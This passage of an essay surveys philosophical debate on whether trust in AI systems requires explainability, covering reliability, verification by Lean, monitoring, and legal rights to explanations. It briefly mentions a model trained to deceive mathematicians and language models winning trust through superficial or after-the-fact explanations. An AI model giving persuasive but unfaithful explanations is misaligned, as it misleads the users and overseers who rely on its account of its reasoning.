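London (2019) defends opaque systems by comparing them with the rest of medicine. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and London argues that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed. This argument assumes that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman points out that several studies have looked for a clear trade-off between the two and found none. Where an explainable system is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason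 to prefer the opaque one.

Buijsman's main objection is that the doctor's decision, not the system's output, directly affects patients. In a study by Dell'Acqua (2022), 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse, spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks than those with a 75% accurate one, so the better system had probably made them less careful.

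Buijsman concludes that even people who care only about results have a reason to want explanations. The experiments he cites show that accurate systems can lead to bad decisions, but not that explanations would prevent this. He acknowledges that current explanations usually don't do what he wants them to. A hospital might get better results by making doctors record their own diagnosis first, or by sometimes giving them a case with a known answer to check whether they are paying attention.

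Another objection is that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, list this among the common concerns about their view. Durán and Pozzi explain why someone might think so by defining trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as an expectation of goodwill. You may feel betrayed by a doctor who knowingly acts against your interests, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by a light bulb. If trust always includes such an expectation, a perfect record could justify relying on an AI system but not trusting it.

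### Which kinds of trust need explanations

In 2024 the Australian government published a policy on its own use of AI. The government was concerned that public trust in AI was low, and recommended making the use of AI explainable. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, rejects the assumption that trust requires explainability. He accepts that some kinds of trust do require it, but argues that these are the wrong kinds of trust to have in AI.

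Baron explained the distinction in a 2025 radio interview on Philosopher's Zone, *AI, reliability and trust*. If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you may expect them to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. To trust them in this way, you need some idea of why they act as they do, which is a kind of explanation. But current AI systems almost certainly can't feel goodwill or obligation, so Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust them in this way, even with an explanation.

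More moderate kinds of trust have no such requirement. One is to rely on something without constantly asking whether you should. Another is to let a system make decisions on your behalf, as you might give a lawyer power of attorney, and expect it to work as its makers promised. Baron argues that good evidence of past performance is enough for both. He imagines finding an alien device in a field that is extremely good at recommending recipes you like. After using it for long enough, you could reasonably rely on it even if it were impossible in principle to explain. He adds that an explanation would make it easier to rely on the device, so explanations can promote trust without being necessary for it.

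This is persuasive if trust means willingness to depend on a system, as it does in most of the experiments. But trust that comes from a good record is warranted only if it would fall when the record got worse, and someone who has stopped asking questions may not notice the change. The recruiters with the better system seem to have ended up in this position. Someone therefore still has to count the mistakes, even if users can reasonably stop worrying about each recommendation.

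Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), arguing that opaque AI systems are not proper objects of trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends Baron's case as stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson puts it, Baron claims that we can appropriately trust unexplainable systems given "a sound inductive basis", meaning good evidence from past cases about future ones. If past success can't provide such a basis, Baron's argument fails even for the moderate kinds of trust.

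Some philosophers place trust in people rather than in AI systems. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists depend on one another through trust, which is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for what they do. AI systems are not such agents, so scientists can only rely on them, and opacity makes that reliance blind. She also argues that developers can't take the required responsibility for a system whose workings they don't know.

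Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan can point to deposits in the brain, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. But she can't be sure that the deposits were the only thing that influenced her. If this kind of opacity ruled out trust, we could not trust any scientist.

The reply counters a demand for full transparency, but Peters still wants developers to monitor their systems, work with scientific experts, and provide explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose. Human and AI opacity also differ, because people have long experience of how other people go wrong and much less of how neural networks do. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software slowed cars down on the motorway after mistaking the full moon for an orange traffic light, an error no driving examiner would think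 to test for in a human learner.

### Whether past success carries over

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, challenges the premise that Baron needs. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, but denies that past success is enough to justify that reliance.

The general record of deep learning in science is little help because nobody knows how many attempts failed. A particular model has its own record, usually its accuracy on test cases left out of its training. But Duede points out that unusual cases can be much more common in the real world than in a test. Training can also produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use, a problem known as underspecification.

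To see the first problem, suppose a system has made 1,000 diagnoses at a hospital without a mistake. If future patients are like past ones, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. Now suppose it always fails on a rare type of case, seen in one patient in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 patients had it. If the hospital sells the system to a clinic where one patient in 20 has it, the system will be wrong there at least 5% of the time, and the clinic could not have predicted this from the system's perfect record.

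The second problem could arise with the pneumonia system. A version that relied on the lungs and one that relied on the stamp might perform equally well at the hospitals that supplied the test data, but only the first would deserve trust elsewhere.

Baron gives a partial answer in the interview, where he says that reliability includes accuracy across very different cases. He says developers can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy in America, Australia and Europe without examining how it works inside. But such tests would not cover conditions that nobody thought of, such as a full moon low over the motorway.

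Past success supports trust in new conditions only if they resemble the old ones in the features the system relies on. If developers don't know what those features are, they have to test very widely and test again whenever something changes, such as the scanner or the mix of patients. An explanation might save them some of this work by suggesting what to test, which would make it useful but not necessary.

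The alien device seems trustworthy partly because its owner is unusually well placed to judge it. She tastes every dish, so she notices at once if the recipes get worse, and a bad dinner does little harm. A doctor, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a system correctly found no cancer in a patient.

Duede also considers whether we can trust deep learning in the way we trust scientific instruments or human experts. Scientists trust a thermometer because it works by a lawlike physical process, and a simulation because it follows a procedure with a sound theoretical basis. He argues that the justifications for trusting instruments, simulations and experts don't carry over to deep learning, because scientists stand in a different relation to what goes on inside the model. He concludes that trust in deep learning must have a philosophically new kind of justification.

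### Proofs that a computer can check

Duede makes an exception for outputs that people can verify independently, since it then doesn't matter how the system arrived at them. The clearest example is in mathematics. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. It was a famous open problem about the limits of computation until October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

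A proof in Lean is written in a formal language, so checking it doesn't depend on the reader's judgment. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. A proof that passes is equally valid whether the model found it by insight or after millions of failed attempts, and even if someone trained the model to deceive mathematicians.

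People who rely on the result still have to trust that the kernel works properly, that the proof uses no extra assumption that nobody has proved, and that the statement in Lean really is the Unique Games Conjecture. To check the last of these, someone has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof. None of these depends on how the model works.

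The proof may well explain why the conjecture is true, but an explanation of the system would have to show how the model found the proof. People can safely rely on this output of an opaque system without such an explanation, and they do not need to trust the system, because Lean checks the proof. If the same model says informally that another conjecture is probably true, Lean provides no direct support for that claim.

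A defender of the necessity claim could correctly say that the trust has moved to Lean, which experts can explain because its kernel is small enough to read. But most mathematicians who accept a result checked in Lean have not read the kernel. They trust the people who have, and Lean's long record of use. At most, the example suggests that somebody should be able to explain the checker, which is a much weaker requirement than explaining the AI.

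Few other tasks allow checks like this, because several conditions have to hold at once. The first is an exact definition of success. Programmers can prove that software meets its specification, but a specification can leave out something important, such as a fairness requirement for a hiring system.

The check must also be possible before anyone acts on the answer. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis of cancer, but often the only way to confirm that a patient is healthy is to wait. Some answers can never be checked. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the only mistakes in the bank's records are loans it made that weren't repaid.

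Finally, the check has to be quick enough to apply to every answer. Duede gives the example of identifying galaxies in images, which astronomers can do themselves but only slowly. If they checked all of a system's answers by hand, they would save no time by using it. If they instead check a random sample of 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the answers are wrong, which still allows for nearly 10,000 mistakes in a million galaxies. That may be accurate enough for estimating how common a type of galaxy is, but not for a patient who wants to know about one scan and still has to rely on the system's track record.

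### When there is no time to explain

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* argues that explanation can't always replace trust, because an explanation may not succeed in time even when both sides want it to. In one example, an engineer has to explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor during a clinical consultation. The best starting point might be the doctor's habit of getting second opinions, but the engineer may start with the mathematics and run out of time.

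In the paper's model, the explainer knows a network of concepts, one of which needs explaining. The listener already knows some of the others. The explainer tries one concept at a time until the listener knows one, then connects it to the concept that needs explaining. In the simplest version, every concept connects to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, finding a shared one takes N/(K + 1) attempts on average.

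| Shared concepts | Average attempts if the explainer has 300 concepts | If the explainer has 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 30 | 300 |
| 29 | 10 | 100 |

The second column of attempts shows why knowing more can make explaining harder. The expert has more concepts to search through, and if the listener knows no more than before, most of the added concepts are useless as starting points.

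Each attempt takes time, and neither side knows how many concepts they share. Suppose they initially consider every number equally likely, from none to all of them. The chance of success is then 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second if the first fails, and 1/4 on the third if both fail, because each failure suggests that they share fewer concepts than they thought. (The paper's formula gives slightly less than 1/3 for the second attempt, apparently because of an algebra slip.) If success is worth ten times as much as the time an attempt takes, they should give up after eight failures, because the ninth attempt has only a 1/10 chance of success and is no longer worth more than the time it takes. With 300 concepts, they would be right to stop even though they should still be 97% sure that they share at least one, and therefore that an explanation exists.

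People who start out confident that they have a certain amount in common should continue the conversation for longer, since a few failures will hardly change their estimate. This is one way trust might have to come before explanation, because a listener who expects the conversation to be productive will give it more time. The paper's main conclusion is broader: when explanation fails, people have to choose between rejecting a potentially valuable output and accepting it because they trust the system's competence.

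The paper presents its assumptions as favourable to explanation, and some of them are. In its model, the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long, and all concepts are connected to one another, which real concepts are not. But the explainer searches more or less blindly, unlike a good teacher. An engineer who had explained random forests to ten doctors would start by comparing the method to getting second opinions, and a chatbot can ask what the user already knows. The model therefore proves that explanation can fail under otherwise good conditions, but it does not show how often this happens.

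The paper's argument also leaves out checking the output, which is how mathematicians avoid having to choose between rejecting it and trusting it. Even where people have no alternative to trusting a system, the system may not deserve their trust. The paper warns that language models can win trust with superficial explanations, and that people may then ask for fewer real ones. It also describes trust as an inferior substitute for explanation in one important respect, because someone who accepts an answer on trust can use it but can't adapt it to a new problem or explain it to anyone else.

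As a remedy, it proposes giving AI systems verifiable records of reliability on particular kinds of task, like the record that makes people trust calculators. This might favour specialised systems over general-purpose ones, whose reliability is harder to verify. But few specialised systems have a task that, like a calculator's arithmetic, is the same in every hospital.

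## Whether explanations should aim at trust

People who trust a calculator do not check its sums. Some philosophers think that trusting something means relying on it without monitoring it, or while monitoring it less than you otherwise would. If they are right, explanations are an odd way to produce trust, because people who read an explanation to see whether an answer is right are checking the answer.

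Most experiments on trust in AI measure only whether people are willing to depend on a system, and a doctor can be willing to do that while still checking its diagnoses. Hospitals that buy AI systems often hope for a stronger kind of trust, in which doctors don't check the diagnoses, because a system saves a doctor little time if she repeats its work.

### Reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi distinguish three kinds of trust. Someone with simple trust relies on a system without monitoring it but has no beliefs about whether it is trustworthy. Someone with reflective trust believes that it is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines this belief with reliance without monitoring, and explanations would have to produce this kind. The belief must also be justified, be caused by the system's trustworthiness, and be the reason the person monitors the system less.

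Whether someone trusts a system in this sense depends on why they don't monitor it. A physician who has read about a system's excellent test results may think well of it but still wish he could check its outputs, which his hospital does not allow. He relies on the system without monitoring it, but he does not trust it, because his reason for not checking is the hospital's rule rather than his good opinion of the system.

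Ferrario and Loi describe four types of physician, who differ in what they believe and how much they monitor.

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy | The trained, technology-savvy physician | The careful physician |
| Has no such belief | The naive enthusiast | The sceptic |

The trained physician has used the system many times, knows what mistakes it tends to make and has discussed its internal logic in depth with the engineers. The careful physician thinks it does what it promises, but only if a skilled person watches for obvious errors. The enthusiast relies on it because colleagues recommended it or because its interface is easy to use. The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used it. Explanations would foster trust if they helped turn the others into the trained physician. Ferrario and Loi argue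 that they do not:

1. Explanations foster a user's trust only if they justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, justify less monitoring.
2. A trustworthy system is a reliable one, and explanations do not measure reliability. Tests do.
3. A user who consults an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is monitoring the system.
4. So explanations do not contribute to the user's justified trust.

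The conclusion allows that a doctor might in fact relax after seeing an explanation. She just wouldn't be justified in doing so.

Explanations can be evidence about a system's reliability even though they do not measure it. If a heatmap highlights a hospital's stamp, a doctor has good reason to think that the pneumonia system will fail at other hospitals. Ferrario and Loi consider a similar objection, in which a patient learns that developers used explanations to test and improve a system. They reply that developers can measure the finished system's reliability without explanations, and that nobody should prefer an explainable system tested on limited data to an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. That seems right, but it shows only that trust can be justified without explanations. Explanations could still contribute to justified trust, and they probably do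 when all the test cases come from the same few hospitals.

The argument is also weaker when we consider change over time. A doctor who reads the explanation of every diagnosis this month is monitoring the system, but what she learns may justify less checking next month. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can increase later trust only if they led someone to make the system more reliable, and that other methods have to confirm the improvement. But a doctor can learn that a system is reliable without making it more reliable. The trained physician in their own example seems to have done this, since he formed his well-founded belief partly by discussing the system's internal logic with engineers. What they told him was presumably an explanation.

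It is unclear whether less monitoring means fewer checks or less time spent checking. Suppose a doctor checks one in five of an AI system's diagnoses and spends three minutes on each check, an average of 36 seconds per diagnosis. Explanations then allow her to check a diagnosis in 20 seconds, so she checks them all. She now makes five times as many checks but spends only a little more than half as much time on them. If trust is the absence of monitoring, her trust has fallen when measured by the number of checks and risen when measured by time. Neither measure tracks whether the quick checks catch as many mistakes as the slow ones, which is what matters to her patients.

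### Trusting the doctor and the system together

Ferrario and Loi think that explanations can support a different kind of trust, which patients place in a doctor and an AI system together. Patients usually depend on a doctor who uses an AI system rather than on the system alone, and a doctor who understands the system better may be more likely to doubt its answers when doubt is warranted. Explanations could then make the pair more reliable and justify patients in monitoring the pair less, even though the doctor monitors the system more. This resolves the apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if they can count on its users not to trust it completely.

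Whether explanations help a doctor working with an AI system depends on how many mistakes they lead her to correct and how many they lead her to make. Suppose the system answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If, without explanations, the doctor overrules six of its wrong answers and four of its right ones, the pair gets 92 right. If explanations make her more suspicious and she overrules seven wrong answers and ten right ones, the pair gets 87 right, fewer than the 90 they would get if she accepted every answer.

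Experiments on whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones have had mixed results. DHInsights (2026) reports on a recent study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images with various kinds of help, including an AI prediction alone and explanations written by a language model. The results suggest that adding explanations can sometimes do more harm than good, perhaps because people find them too persuasive.

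Ferrario and Loi suggest that patients can treat explainability as a sign that a doctor and system are reliable together. Data on how well individual doctors work with a system are hard to produce, and hospitals are unlikely to show them to patients. But the sign is useful only if explanations make doctors and systems more reliable together. A hospital could test this by comparing its doctors' diagnoses with and without explanations. Patients could then rely on that result directly, for the same reason that Ferrario and Loi prefer tests to explanations as evidence about the system alone.

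### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that trusting something means having an unquestioning attitude toward it. If you trust a climbing rope to hold you, you are disposed to accept immediately that it will, and to deflect questions about whether you should accept this. On this view, if you have stopped checking the rope but still worry about it, you do not fully trust it. Evidence against the rope can still change your mind when you trust it, but the evidence has to be stronger than it would if you were open to the question.

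Nguyen presents this as a very common form of trust, though not the only one. People have limited attention, so they cannot question everything they depend on. An experienced climber who never thinks about the rope can concentrate on the climb.

The account also explains why good reasons may not be enough to produce trust. A beginning climber may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still be unable to stop worrying halfway up a wall. Nguyen describes a training method in which beginners repeatedly climb slightly above their last anchor point and jump off, until falling bores them. They have good reasons to trust the rope before the first jump, but come to trust it only through repetition. If trust in AI works the same way, a doctor might fully accept an explanation of a system but come to trust the system only after months of uneventful use.

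Narayanan and Tan (2023), in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, use this account to argue that explainability and trust conflict. Explanations improve decisions only if decision-makers monitor the system carefully and think critically about the explanations, whereas trust inclines them to set aside questions about the system's reliability. An organisation that wants both is therefore asking its staff to adopt incompatible attitudes. Atf and Lewis, who carried out the meta-analysis of 90 studies, describe the same dilemma.

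Even if explanations produced trust, people who came to trust the system would stop giving the explanations the attention that made them useful. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on their task when they had the more accurate AI system. They may have been losing the habit of scrutiny because they trusted the system. The experiment did not test whether they would also have ignored explanations.

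### Ways around the conflict

Complete trust and constant scrutiny are incompatible, but a doctor needs neither. Dispositions can be stronger or weaker, so Nguyen accepts that trust comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. You can trust a friend's knowledge of films and still question one claim about a film's cast. A doctor could similarly accept most diagnoses and read the explanation only when a diagnosis surprises her. But she will miss the mistakes that look normal. If 50 diagnoses out of 1,000 are wrong and only 20 of those surprise her, she will not read the explanations for the other 30, so they cannot help her, however good they are.

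Trust can also follow scrutiny. Nguyen separates what trust is from how someone came to have it. If you decide to trust a rope because it has held you many times, you are deciding to stop questioning it. Likewise, a doctor might study a system's explanations closely for three months and then stop questioning it. If the system later gets worse, for example after a software update, she may not notice because she is no longer inclined to check.

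She can reduce this risk by continuing to ask general questions after she stops asking particular ones. Nguyen gives the example of a scientist who studies the failings of human memory. The scientist worries about memory in general, including her own, but doesn't question her memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a doctor could accept each day's diagnoses and still attend a monthly review of the system's mistakes. The review might eventually make her question particular diagnoses too, as it should if the system is getting worse.

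Another possibility, which Narayanan and Tan suggest, is for some people to trust while others deliberate. Auditors could study the explanations while doctors rely on the system, or doctors could study them while patients rely on the doctors. These arrangements would catch different mistakes. Auditors who look at a sample of cases might discover that a system recognises hospital stamps, but they can't help a patient whose scan was not in the sample. Her own doctor might notice the error, but checking would take up some of the time the system was meant to save.

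Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that explanations serve different purposes for two groups. People who make decisions with an algorithm need explanations so that they can accept, change or reject its recommendations for themselves. People affected by the decisions need explanations so that their trust is warranted, because they expect a fair procedure as well as an accurate result. Cheon holds that there is a duty to explain to each group, but that other considerations can outweigh it, such as the greater accuracy of an opaque diagnostic system.

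Under this division, no one has to hold both attitudes, because only the affected people have to trust. But it is doubtful that explanations can warrant their trust. The philosopher Scott Robbins argued that a refused loan applicant usually lacks the knowledge to judge whether, for example, a high debt-to-income ratio is a good reason for refusal. Cheon replies that an explanation may be necessary without being sufficient. The bouncer problem is a more serious difficulty, because an applicant cannot tell from her own explanation whether the bank discriminates. Her trust in the bank's fairness therefore has to depend on someone else's audit, and the auditor may not need explanations either.

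### Aiming for trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues argue that engineers should aim primarily for trustworthiness and only secondarily for trust. They define a system as trustworthy to a person if it works properly and the person would be justified in believing that it does. They give practical, moral and long-term reasons. The practical reason is that engineers have much more control over how well a system works than over whether people trust it, because trust also depends on advertising, on people's experience with similar systems and on what those around them think.

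The moral reason to aim for trustworthiness rather than trust is that people will probably either stop trusting an untrustworthy system in the long run or keep trusting it by mistake, which can be disastrous. A court that uses a trustworthy system to assess defendants is much less likely to do wrong than one that uses a racist system, whether or not the judge trusts the system.

The long-term reason, called sustainability, is that people's trust depends heavily on their experience. If a company persuades people to trust a bad system, the system's failures may destroy that trust. People who use a trustworthy system can adjust their trust to what it can do, and may come to trust it more as it continues to work well.

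Explanations help with the second condition in the definition. Suppose an oncologist knows nothing about how a cancer-detection system works, and an engineer gives her an accurate explanation that she understands. She may remain as wary as before, but if she came to believe that the system works properly, she would now have better grounds for that belief. If those grounds are good enough, the system has become trustworthy to her even though her trust has not risen. Kästner and colleagues therefore think that explanations can contribute to trustworthiness whatever experiments find about trust. Whether someone's belief would be justified is a question for epistemology, the theory of knowledge, not psychology.

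That is only partly true. Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, roughly that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. An explanation that the oncologist misunderstands will not justify her belief, and whether people understand explanations is a question for psychology. Explanations are also not the only way to meet the condition. Good results from varied tests could also justify the oncologist's belief if she saw them, and by Ferrario and Loi's argument they would justify it better.

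A more practical objection is that a trustworthy system does little good if few people use it. Suppose one system would improve doctors' accuracy by ten percentage points, but only a fifth of them are willing to use it. Another would improve it by five points, and four-fifths are willing. Averaged over all the doctors, accuracy improves by two points with the first system and four with the second. The long-term reason does not fully answer this objection, because people have to use a system before good results can lead them to trust it.

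Kästner and colleagues accept that the ideal is a trustworthy system that people also trust, and they want researchers to study how to win trust for systems that deserve it. Explanations may not be the best way to win that trust. A hospital could instead let doctors try the better system on old cases with known diagnoses, which would give them experience with the system and evidence of its accuracy.

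Because the definition makes trustworthiness relative to a person, the cancer-detection system can become trustworthy to the oncologist without changing. This is awkward for a regulator who wants to certify a system once for everybody. The regulator could certify only that the system works properly, and separately require the company to give doctors and patients the evidence they need.

People may still disagree about what "works properly" means. *The epistemologies of trust* argues that attempts to define trustworthy AI have failed because people approach it with different worldviews, not because of a technical gap. Some treat trust as something to measure, while others treat it as a matter of social relationships or power. These groups could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a court should use the system.

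### Contesting, correcting and justifying decisions

A refused loan applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake, and may have no wish to trust it. If the explanation lists two missed payments and she can prove that she made both payments, she can ask the bank to correct its records and decide again. For this purpose, an explanation has to include something she can check and dispute.

BMJ's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) applies the same idea to AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. AMIE's step-by-step reasoning may partly be an after-the-fact justification. But AMIE can also base its decisions on clinical guidelines, which people can use to verify and contest its recommendations. The article suggests that this may deserve more weight than the appearance of careful reasoning.

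Explanations can also help people find faults, even if the system's users have stopped reading them. Narayanan and Tan point out that explanations can help investigators work out how a harmful malfunction happened and how to prevent another. Investigators need these explanations to be faithful, but the explanations don't have to reassure anyone.

Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* gives consent as a further aim. It argues that patients cannot give fully informed consent to a treatment that a doctor justifies with a black-box model, because the doctor can't explain how the model reached its prediction. This seems too strong. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) notes that people have relied on paracetamol for decades although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Patients can give informed consent to such a drug if they know its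 benefits, risks and alternatives, and they might reasonably expect the same information about a treatment that a model recommends.

Babic and colleagues mainly argue that people affected by an algorithm's decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. They use "explanation" to mean an account that should identify the reasons that actually led to a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision was right. They compare this to an appeal court, which examines the reasons a trial judge gave and does not normally ask what really motivated the judge.

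In one example from Babic and colleagues, an algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the other 50 to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is Black, ranks 57th. Learning which inputs lowered his score would not tell him whether the ranking was fair. For that, he needs the people responsible to defend how they allocate kidneys, and Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how they could. Having to defend a decision also checks power, because other people can then challenge the defence.

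Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a justification could be used to placate people and suppress criticism, but they reject this as a reason for giving one. The same worry applies to explanations that aim at trust. If a hospital judges its explanations by how much Tom trusts the ranking afterwards, it has an incentive to choose the ones that make him least likely to complain.

But justifying a policy does not replace explaining a particular decision. Suppose the hospital has an excellent policy, and Tom is in 57th place only because someone recorded the wrong blood type. The decision is wrong even though the policy is justified, and Tom can't find out why unless he learns what information the algorithm used. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if they cannot readily understand it. Even if that is true, Tom might still be unable to correct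 the error. To do so, he needs only an accurate list of the information the algorithm used about him, which is much easier to provide than an account of how a neural network combined it.

### What official texts ask explanations to do

The European Union's AI Act treats explanations mainly as a way for people to understand and challenge decisions. Agent Liability EU's unofficial guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, explains that people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system have the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation. The organisation that used the system to make the decision must provide it, rather than the company that built the system. According to one of the Act's introductory recitals, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

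Article 14 of the Act in effect requires a questioning attitude from people who oversee high-risk systems. They must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard it when necessary.

Some of these rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay may also affect the right to an explanation, because Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

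DARPA's research programme in the United States aimed for explanations that would help users trust AI systems "appropriately". The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is much older than current AI, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the lender's specific reasons. Applicants can use those reasons to dispute an error or improve their chances next time, whether or not they trust the lender.
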